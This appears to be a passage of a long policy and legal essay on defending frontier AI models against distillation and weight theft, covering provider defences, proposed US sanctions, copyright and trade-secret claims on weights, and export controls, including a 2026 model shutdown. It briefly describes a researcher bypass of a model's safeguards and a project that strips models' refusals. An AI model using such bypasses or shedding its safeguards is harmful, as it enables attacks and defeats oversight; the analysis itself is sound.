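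A stronger objection, from O'Shei, is that hiding the reasoning may let a bad process run longer before anyone notices, because people who run AI agents read the reasoning to see whether an agent is going wrong. He admits that written reasoning is not always reliable, but his concern is serious for agents that can delete files or spend money. A provider could monitor the hidden reasoning on the customer's behalf, though the customer would have to trust the provider to notice the right things.

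### Finding the accounts behind a campaign

A single account in one of these campaigns may not look unusual. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges, spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic says it looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and very similar prompts aimed at one ability. Volume alone is a poor guide because heavy business use can produce some of the same signals, as eSecurity Planet notes.

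Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began, according to 许. It has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, categories that people had often exploited to set up false accounts. Honest students and small companies now face the stricter checks too.

Anthropic also uses a classifier, a program that checks each request, to block attempts to extract reasoning. It wrongly flags fewer than one honest request in a thousand. The share of flagged requests that are real extraction attempts depends on how common such attempts are. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of attempts and wrongly flags exactly 0.1% of honest requests.

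| Share of requests that attempt extraction | Attempts blocked per million requests | Honest requests blocked per million | Share of all blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |

The second row shows that when extraction is rare, most of the people blocked by even a very accurate classifier can be honest. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked in this way, to make repeated attempts expensive. Some honest customers will therefore pay for the classifier's mistakes, though most of them will pay very little.

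Defending against this kind of copying also costs the provider money. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, and a meaningful amount of revenue with it. A company that does nothing keeps that money, at least for a while, which is one reason not to assume that every provider will defend itself equally well.

### Sharing intelligence and altering answers

If only one provider has good defences, a distiller can move to another. Anthropic makes this point and has urged other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar measures. It shares technical signs of distillation with them and with the authorities. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote a memo on distillation. According to PC Gamer, the White House planned to share information with American companies and help them coordinate.

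Providers that share information could detect a campaign that looks small to each of them separately, and corroboration from other companies helped Anthropic identify who was behind some of the accounts. Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation this sharing prevents. Sharing also reduces customers' privacy, since the useful details include payment records and network addresses. A mistake by one provider could also get an innocent customer banned by several.

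The most controversial proposal, made by the three agencies, is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers. It is among the recommended actions listed in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. The Next Web objects that anyone a provider wrongly suspected would receive worse answers without knowing it. This mistake is worse than a refusal, because a customer whose request fails can complain or go elsewhere, but one who receives subtly wrong code may use it.

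It is also unclear how well small alterations would work. Li and colleagues (2025) found that training a student model on reasoning that contained mistakes reduced its performance by only about 3%, as long as the steps still followed a sensible order. A provider might have to damage its answers badly to make them useless for training, and a distiller who filtered them would then be more likely to notice. Until someone shows a large effect, openly refusing or limiting suspicious accounts seems a better choice.

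### Proposed sanctions and bills

Governments could punish distillation instead of relying on providers to prevent it. In June 2026 Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

The most discussed penalty is being put on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not send controlled goods or technology to without a licence. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found in mid-October that the government had added no company to the list for distillation. Z.AI was already on it and, if the September advisory is correct, still took billions of tokens from American models. Listing a company can make it harder for the company to buy chips, but providers still have to identify the accounts it uses.

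Several proposals were before Congress in the autumn:

- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, is aimed directly at distillation. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models from a list of Chinese developers. It also covers models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation. It was not law when Zhou wrote in October.
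- The China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", as well as software built on them. It was also still a proposal in October.

The last two would reduce what Chinese developers can earn in the United States but would not stop them from collecting answers. Section 1651 could also affect American companies. A model that an American developer trained on a Chinese model's answers would count as derived if those answers contributed substantially, even if the two models shared no weights. Officials would have to decide what counts as substantial, even though it is hard to measure how much a student model gained from another model's answers.

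In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Their recommendations, which have no legal force, include a group headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction".

Supporters of legislation disagree with those who would leave the matter to companies. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that technical defences have not changed the incentives and will not deter Chinese laboratories. David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, has suggested that companies' own defences could make government action less urgent, according to Zhou. The results that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in the autumn strengthen Sacks's case, but they also show that the companies with the best defences lose revenue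 by using them. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese companies over distillation.

### The claim that distillation makes weight security pointless

A rival can try to reproduce a model's abilities by training its own model on the original's answers. This removes the reason to spend heavily on guarding the original's weights only if the new model matches the original, is ready soon enough to matter, and costs little enough to make.

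**The student can fall short of the teacher.** In DeepSeek's experiments, even the best student model scored lower than R1 on all three tests. Kratsios's memo, as quoted by ASIS International, described distilled models only as appearing "to perform comparably on select benchmarks". A thief who takes the weights, by contrast, gets all of the model's abilities, including those nobody would have thought to ask about.

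A student model can still come very close to its teacher in a particular area. The two House committees cite an American developer's report that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says Z.AI distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models while developing the model. Z.AI also did its own research and training, so distillation may explain only part of the result. A student's weaker performance in other subjects does little to reduce the risk of cyberattacks.

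Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release about five months before Z.AI's model matched it. Distillers can start collecting answers within a day of a launch, as MiniMax did, but they still have to train and test their own model. Five months is a long wait for an attacker who wants abilities that defenders haven't prepared for, but it may be acceptable to a company that wants to sell a cheaper product.

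Outsiders cannot collect answers from a model that its developer uses only internally. Of the two routes, training on a model's answers and stealing its weights, only theft is open to them.

A model's answers are fairly cheap to buy. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the alleged Alibaba campaign contained 2,000 tokens, at a price of $25 per million tokens, the total would be about $1.4 million. If they were long coding sessions of 50,000 tokens each, at an average of $5 per million because most of the text was input, the total would be about $7.2 million. By comparison, RAND cited a figure of $78 million for training GPT-4.

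Besides the answers, the distiller needs a capable student model and the chips to train it. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. This suggests that Moonshot's progress depends heavily on chips as well as on other companies' answers. A small group could avoid much of the expense by starting from an open-weight model and teaching it one narrow skill, as the *s1* experiment did with sixteen chips in under half an hour, but it could not make a general rival to a frontier model that way. A group that stole a frontier model's weights would need only enough chips to run the model.

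The argument is therefore most persuasive when the model is already on public sale and the likely thief is a well-funded AI company that can wait several months. Even then, a stolen copy would spare that company the wait and much of the training. Criminals who cannot train a frontier model, and states that want a model its developer has never offered to the public, have far more to gain from theft than from distillation.

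## Copyright, trade secrets and licence terms

A developer may have three kinds of legal claim if someone copies its weights without permission or a rival trains on its model's answers. Copyright binds everyone, including people who have never dealt with the developer. Trade secret law binds people who took the weights by improper means, or who got them knowing that someone else had taken them that way. A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Copyright would be the most useful once copies start passing between strangers, but it may not cover weights.

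### Whether weights have an author

Copyright protects works that people create. Engineers write the training program and choose the data, but the program calculates the weights, and nobody chooses their individual values. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, therefore treats weights as the product of training rather than human authorship, though it says copyright may protect code that a person wrote. Copyright also protects compiled software, which, like weights, is a mass of numbers that people cannot read, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* mentions this as a possible argument for protecting weights. The comparison is weak because compiled software is translated from a program that somebody wrote, and weights are not.

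US courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. Protection is unlikely, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). The closest case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which an appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, as Penn Libraries explains. Thaler had named his machine as the author of a work, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a company names its engineers. In 2025 the US Copyright Office said that writing prompts does not by itself make someone the author of an AI's output. Engineers have more influence over training than prompt writers have over output, but they don't control the individual weights.

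**European Union.** Copyright requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, which raises the same difficulty. The EU also has a database right that requires investment instead of creativity. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that this right covers investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data, and training creates the weights. American developers would probably not qualify anyway, since the right is for makers based in the EU.

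**United Kingdom.** Developers have their best argument for copyright in model weights here. Under a 1988 statute, when a computer generates a work with no human author, the author is whoever made the necessary arrangements. No court has decided whether this rule covers weights. In a consultation opened in December 2024, the government proposed abolishing the rule unless evidence showed that it was useful.

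### Meta's takedown notices

American law lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove infringing material without first going to court. A site that complies promptly avoids liability for what its users posted, so most sites comply.

Meta used this procedure after its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023. Its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), sent to the code-sharing site GitHub on 20 March, complained about llama-dl, a project that helped people download the model. GitHub applied the notice to the project and its copies, 403 repositories in all. Meta described itself as owner of the copyright "and/or" other exclusive rights, and did not explain why copyright would cover a language model. Hugging Face received a similar request, and in *Legal issue(s)* a staff member, osanseviero, asked both sides to discuss it in public.

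The user behind llama-dl sent GitHub a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not apply. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the owner sues. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, GitHub restored the material and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action. Meta may have stopped partly because a lawsuit could have ended with a ruling that nobody owns copyright in weights, which would have weakened every later takedown notice.

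Notices can still work against people who want to avoid a legal dispute. In May 2026 the Heretic project, which makes software that removes a model's refusals, said it had taken down its altered versions of Llama after a notice from a firm acting for Meta. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a repost from a Reddit forum, does not give the notice's legal basis, so Meta may have relied on its licence instead of copyright. The project also said it was setting up mirrors on other sites so that no single host could cut it off. Takedowns make a model harder to find on well-known sites, but they don't remove copies people have already saved.

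### What makes weights a trade secret

Trade secret law does not require an author. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that the American statute protects information if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The law firm thinks frontier model weights qualify. Written Description (2025), a legal blog, says they "potentially" do.

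Trade secret law requires only reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A developer whose security falls short of RAND's SL3 could still have a good claim if it encrypted the weights, limited access and made staff sign confidentiality agreements. Its claim would be much weaker if it had sent the weights to customers without a confidentiality agreement.

A developer's trade secret claim to leaked weights weakens as they spread. If one rival steals the weights and doesn't share them, they are still secret from everyone else and the developer can sue. If the thief posts them online, the developer can still sue the thief, and perhaps the first people who knowingly downloaded stolen weights. Once the weights are generally known, they are no longer a trade secret, so the developer has no trade secret claim against later downloaders. A developer that publishes its own weights gives up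 its trade secret claim to them immediately, though its unpublished data and training methods can remain secret.

Distillation is a harder case. American law allows reverse engineering, and a rival could argue that learning from a product's answers qualifies. The developer could reply that the rival used false identities, since the statute lists misrepresentation among improper means. But it would still have to identify a secret that the rival took. The weights never left the developer's machines, and the developer sold the answers to anyone who paid. Reasoning that the developer hides from users is a better candidate, so the steps Anthropic and OpenAI have taken to conceal it may also help them in court.

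### Prosecutions and lawsuits so far

Lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies increasingly file trade secret suits, partly because they have few other intellectual property rights to rely on.

The most serious criminal case is against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between 2022 and 2023 while founding an AI company in China. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes designs for Google's AI chips and network cards, and software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but does not mention model weights.

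A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. The judge later threw out the seven convictions for economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). The seven remaining counts, for trade secret theft, each carried up to ten years in prison. Ding received a sentence of one year less a day, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

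The prospect of prison and a criminal record probably deters many engineers, who have well-paid careers to lose. It should matter much less to someone who plans to leave the country, and a foreign intelligence service has no reason to care. Ding's light sentence may also reflect how badly he carried out the theft. The judge called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling covered by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

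Companies have found it difficult to hold a rival responsible for trade secrets that a new employee brings from a previous job. Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025; its *Complaint* (2025) includes claims for trade secret theft and breach of a confidentiality agreement. xAI then sued OpenAI, but a judge dismissed that case for the second and final time in June 2026. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that asking a new employee about past work was not enough to support xAI's claim.

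If the case had continued, xAI would have faced the problem of showing that a particular stolen file or method had influenced a rival's model, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses. This should be easier to show for stolen weights than for stolen methods, because even an altered copy of the weights often keeps measurable traces of the original.

Other recent cases also concern something other than weights:

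- Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, accused a former employee and a competitor, Mercor, over more than 100 confidential documents, according to Gizmodo.
- Apple's suit against OpenAI is about hardware and unreleased products. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claims.
- Prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, as Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports.

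The reported allegations in these cases are not mainly about stolen weights, so they are of little help in predicting how a court would treat such a theft.

### Terms of service and weight licences

A provider's terms of service can forbid customers from using its model's answers to train a competing model, even if the answers are not protected by copyright and are not secret. But the terms bind only the customer, and someone who finds a collection of the answers online has not agreed to them. Suing is also slow and uncertain when the customer used a false name and is based in another country, so providers mostly close the account instead.

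Developers that publish weights attach a licence, and the conditions vary a lot.

| Licence and example | What it requires or forbids | Who could enforce it | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek R1) | Anyone passing on the model must include the copyright notice and licence. It has no limits on use. | DeepSeek | None |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | As MIT, but a product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2". | Moonshot AI | None |
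| Community licence (Llama 3) | Companies that had over 700 million monthly users at its release need Meta's permission. Users must follow a list of banned uses and may not improve other language models with Llama's output. | Meta | Possibly the notice to Heretic, whose legal basis is unclear |
| OpenRAIL-M (early Stable Diffusion) | Bans listed uses, such as exploiting children or giving medical advice. Users must pass the bans on, including to models distilled from the original. | The developers who released the model | None |

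Permissive licences are the most common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found them on 61.4% of 500 leading models, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under the similar MIT licence. Developers who want to ban harmful uses have to write their own terms, because the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, does not allow limits on the field of use. Meta (2024) described its Llama licence as "bespoke open-source style" in a letter to the US Copyright Office after a meeting there. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the RAIL family, which includes OpenRAIL-M, as its example of licences that restrict harmful uses.

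All of these licences are much stronger if copyright covers the weights. Suppose Alice downloads Llama 3 after accepting Meta's terms and posts it on a file-sharing network, and Bob downloads it from there without seeing any terms. Meta could sue Alice for breaking her agreement, but it has no agreement with Bob. He needs Meta's permission to copy the weights only if copyright covers them, in which case the licence is the only permission available to him.

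Even people who download from the official page may not have accepted all the terms the developer intended. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up about a fifth of the 500, but the models' pages don't refer to it. In 2002 an American appeals court refused to hold people to software terms that they would have seen only by scrolling past the download button. A policy on a separate page that the download page doesn't mention would be even harder to enforce.

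The people a licence is meant to protect usually can't enforce it. If someone uses a model to give dangerous medical advice, the patient may have other legal claims, but only the developer can sue for breach of the licence. Suing is expensive, and a developer gains little from suing a user who pays it nothing, which may explain why the last column of the table is nearly empty.

### Getty Images and whether a model copies its training data

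Copyright disputes also arise over whether a model infringes the rights of the people whose work it was trained on, which is a separate question from who owns the model. A court could find both that a model does not contain other people's pictures and that nobody owns copyright in its weights.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image model Stable Diffusion. Getty claimed that training on its photographs was infringement, but dropped the claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025), so the High Court never decided whether the training was lawful.

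Getty's remaining copyright claim was about importing the finished model into the UK, where the law forbids dealing in an "article" that is an "infringing copy". Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* explains that in November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible. But she held that an infringing copy must contain or reproduce the work. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her finding that Stable Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" and hold only patterns learned in training.

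The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. This is the latest step listed in the law firm CMS's case tracker. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain a copy of the work. If it wins, distributing a model in the UK could be unlawful because of how the developer trained it abroad, even if the model has memorised none of its training data.

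The ruling also depends on its facts, because some models memorise parts of their training data. A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, since simple prompts could reproduce them. American law is unsettled. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that the statute does not say whether weights are a copy, although a work might count as "fixed" in them if people can reliably extract it. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) goes further, arguing that a filter on the model's answers makes no difference because the weights still contain the work. That seems right for a developer that publishes its weights, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

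### Ordering a developer to delete a model

An American court can order the destruction of infringing copies and articles used to make them, which might include weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) warns that damages and destruction orders could threaten the existence of companies whose models have memorised many books. It also finds that memorisation varies greatly between models and between books, so a court would have to examine each model for copies.

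Existing deletion orders have come mostly from privacy cases about much smaller systems. In 2022 a federal court approved a settlement in which WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. By contrast, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors in 2025 required it to destroy its pirated book files but not the models it had trained.

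To check that a developer had obeyed an order to delete a model's weights, an inspector would need a list of every machine and backup that had held them. The inspector could then search those machines and backups for files with the model's hash, but this would miss compressed and fine-tuned copies. Finding those would take other tests, and the order would have to specify whether it covered them. If the developer had only ever stored the weights encrypted, destroying the key would make every stored copy useless, provided nobody had kept a second key.

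Perito and Tsudik proposed a stronger check in 2010, for small devices. The inspector sends enough random data to fill all of a machine's storage, then asks for an answer that the machine can compute only if it still has all of that data. A machine that had kept its old files would not have room for all the random data. On a server with 30 terabytes of storage, writing the data at one gigabyte per second would take a little over eight hours, so the method is feasible for a large data centre if many servers run it at once. But the inspector can test only known machines, so a developer could copy a one-terabyte model to a spare disk beforehand and not disclose the disk.

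If the developer has published the weights, a deletion order may stop the developer from offering the model, but the order does not bind people who have already downloaded it. The copyright owner would have to find them and bring separate claims.

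## Export controls and government permission

Export controls let a government stop a developer from sharing its model, even with a willing customer or its own staff, whereas copyright, trade secrets and contracts help the developer stop other people from using it. The United States has applied export controls to AI models twice. A rule issued in January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced models, but officials never enforced it. In June 2026, a letter to Anthropic restricted access to two models that customers could use only through a service, and both went offline worldwide.

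### How American export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also help a foreign military. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification code. It can require a licence to export a listed item, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Whether a licence is needed depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it.

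"Technology" in these rules means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and a company can export it without sending anything abroad. If a firm in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. The firm can show the same material to an engineer who is an American citizen or permanent resident without a licence, because the rules do not count them as a foreign person.

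The regulations generally do not cover published software and technology (those that anyone can obtain and pass on). A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download therefore does not usually need a licence.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and is normally confidential. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, often before announcing a broader restriction.

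These controls work on companies that want to obey the law. A thief who copies a model's weights will ignore the licensing requirement, although prosecutors may be able to add an export offence to the charges.

### The 2025 control on weights

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips but also created classification 4E091 for model weights. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) says the classification covers closed-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations.

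A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. By that estimate, a trillion-parameter model that used all its weights for every token would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A model like Kimi K2, which uses only a small share of its trillion weights for each token, would need about 520 trillion. Two model files of the same size could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold, depending on how much computing their developers used to train them.

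The rule did not control open-weight models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. BIS did not want to restrict closed models that were less powerful than those anyone could already download, so it intended the threshold for closed models to rise as open-weight models improved. For example, if officials judged power by training computation and a company, even a Chinese one, published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would in principle no longer need a licence.

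The rule (BIS, 2025) was otherwise broad. It covered weights produced abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips, as well as fine-tuned or quantized versions of covered foreign models. Companies from a list of close allies could receive weights without applying for a licence if they stored them securely. For instance, if any connection was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as an inference interface. For a one-terabyte model, the threshold is about half a megabit per second.

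The rule was much less strict about people who only used a model. It did not prohibit selling access to a model from foreign data centres in its approval programme, and the government could prohibit this only if it placed the same restriction on computers in the United States.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO found a year later that the rule was still legally in force because Commerce had not taken the formal steps to repeal it, although many accounts treat the announcement as the end of the rule. BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

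Weights no longer have their own entry on the control list, but BIS can still require a licence for technology going to certain recipients or intended for certain uses. It can also write to an individual developer to impose a licence requirement.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

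At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by NewsTimes (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

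The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the former White House adviser. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and said this had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

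Anthropic later tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that. If these results are right, the order did not keep the demonstrated ability from anyone. The government may have worried less about that demonstration than about what a more determined attacker could get from Fable by the same method. It has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how likely that was.

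The shutdown affected people with no apparent connection to the government's concern. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada.

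On 26 June Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5, the more permissive model, returned first because officials could name the organisations that would use it.

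Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

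Members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about the episode in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that other departments had not reviewed it because the law did not require them to. He said that assessing such risks was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, but the government has not explained why this gap justified a worldwide ban.

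### The powers Commerce relied on

The June letter did not use classification 4E091, although that classification was still in the regulations at the time. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two other legal grounds for the letter.

The first is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation process in that section. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

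The second ground is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will obtain an item. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for such a finding. But the regulation covers particular countries, including China and Russia, while the order applied to every foreign national. The government could have argued that a Chinese agent might use a Canadian's account, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything sold online.

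Legion sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the case.

There appears to be no public ruling on Legion's claims. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the company sued, which left little for a court to set aside. American courts sometimes still hear such a case if the government could easily repeat its action, and Legion could cite Lutnick's statement that he might change the terms again. But if the case ends without a decision, the next developer to receive such a letter will have no precedent to rely on.

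### Is using a model an export?

The deeper legal problem is that Anthropic's customers could run the model but never received its weights. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control, and the legal case differs for each.

| What counts as the export | Who would need permission | Strength of the legal case |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who can reach the file, and anyone abroad who receives it | Strongest, since the weights are the technology itself |
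| Particular answers | Foreign users who receive controlled technical information | Plausible, but depends on what each answer contains |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Weakest, and the basis of the June order |

Commerce has some arguments for the broadest version. A model that can explain how to build a controlled weapon may release controlled technology whenever it answers such a question. If its filters cannot reliably stop those answers, blocking all foreign users may be the only way to prevent them. Rozenshtein therefore considers the order at least plausible, though he says its plausibility depends on how good Anthropic's filters were, which the two sides disputed.

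Commerce could also argue that distillation may eventually give a foreign company with access to a model much of what it would have gained from the file. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by comparison with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers a program's source code but not its compiled version, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the compiled version.

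The main difficulty for Commerce is the government's past positions. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer does not receive the software's source code or underlying technology. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website after the June order. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release of it. The Diffusion Rule also allowed access through a service.

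Congress has also acted as though BIS lacks this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreign access to American technology over the internet. The bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Legislators sometimes pass laws to settle a doubt, so the bill does not prove that existing law is too narrow, but together with the three opinions it makes the June order hard to defend as a routine reading of the rules. BIS can change its interpretation, but a court would expect it to explain why, and the letter did not.

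The *Harvard Law Review* essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for published software, because so many people already had access to Fable. This argument seems weaker, since hundreds of millions of people could use the model but none could download it.

Whether export controls cover access to a model or only its weights matters for distillation as well as for ordinary customers. A control on access would make it illegal for foreign rivals to collect a model's answers, which a control on weights alone would not. But it would probably do little to stop them, because people who already open accounts under false names can also lie about their nationality.

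### A voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June 2026, President Trump had signed a much gentler executive order. The order told agencies to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would also choose trusted partners to receive a model early. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, points out that the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

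Critics say the framework has become a licensing system in practice. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward if the framework was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After what happened in June, developers will probably take this as a warning.

OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and it told the government who they were. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

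The framework still differs from a licence, because a developer that ignores it breaks no law and the government would have to find another power to stop it. Early testing can also help developers, since a company would much rather learn of a weakness before release than lose its product three days later. A 30-day review need not delay release if it runs alongside the company's own tests. A full 30-day delay would equal about a quarter of the average lead that closed models have over open-weight ones.

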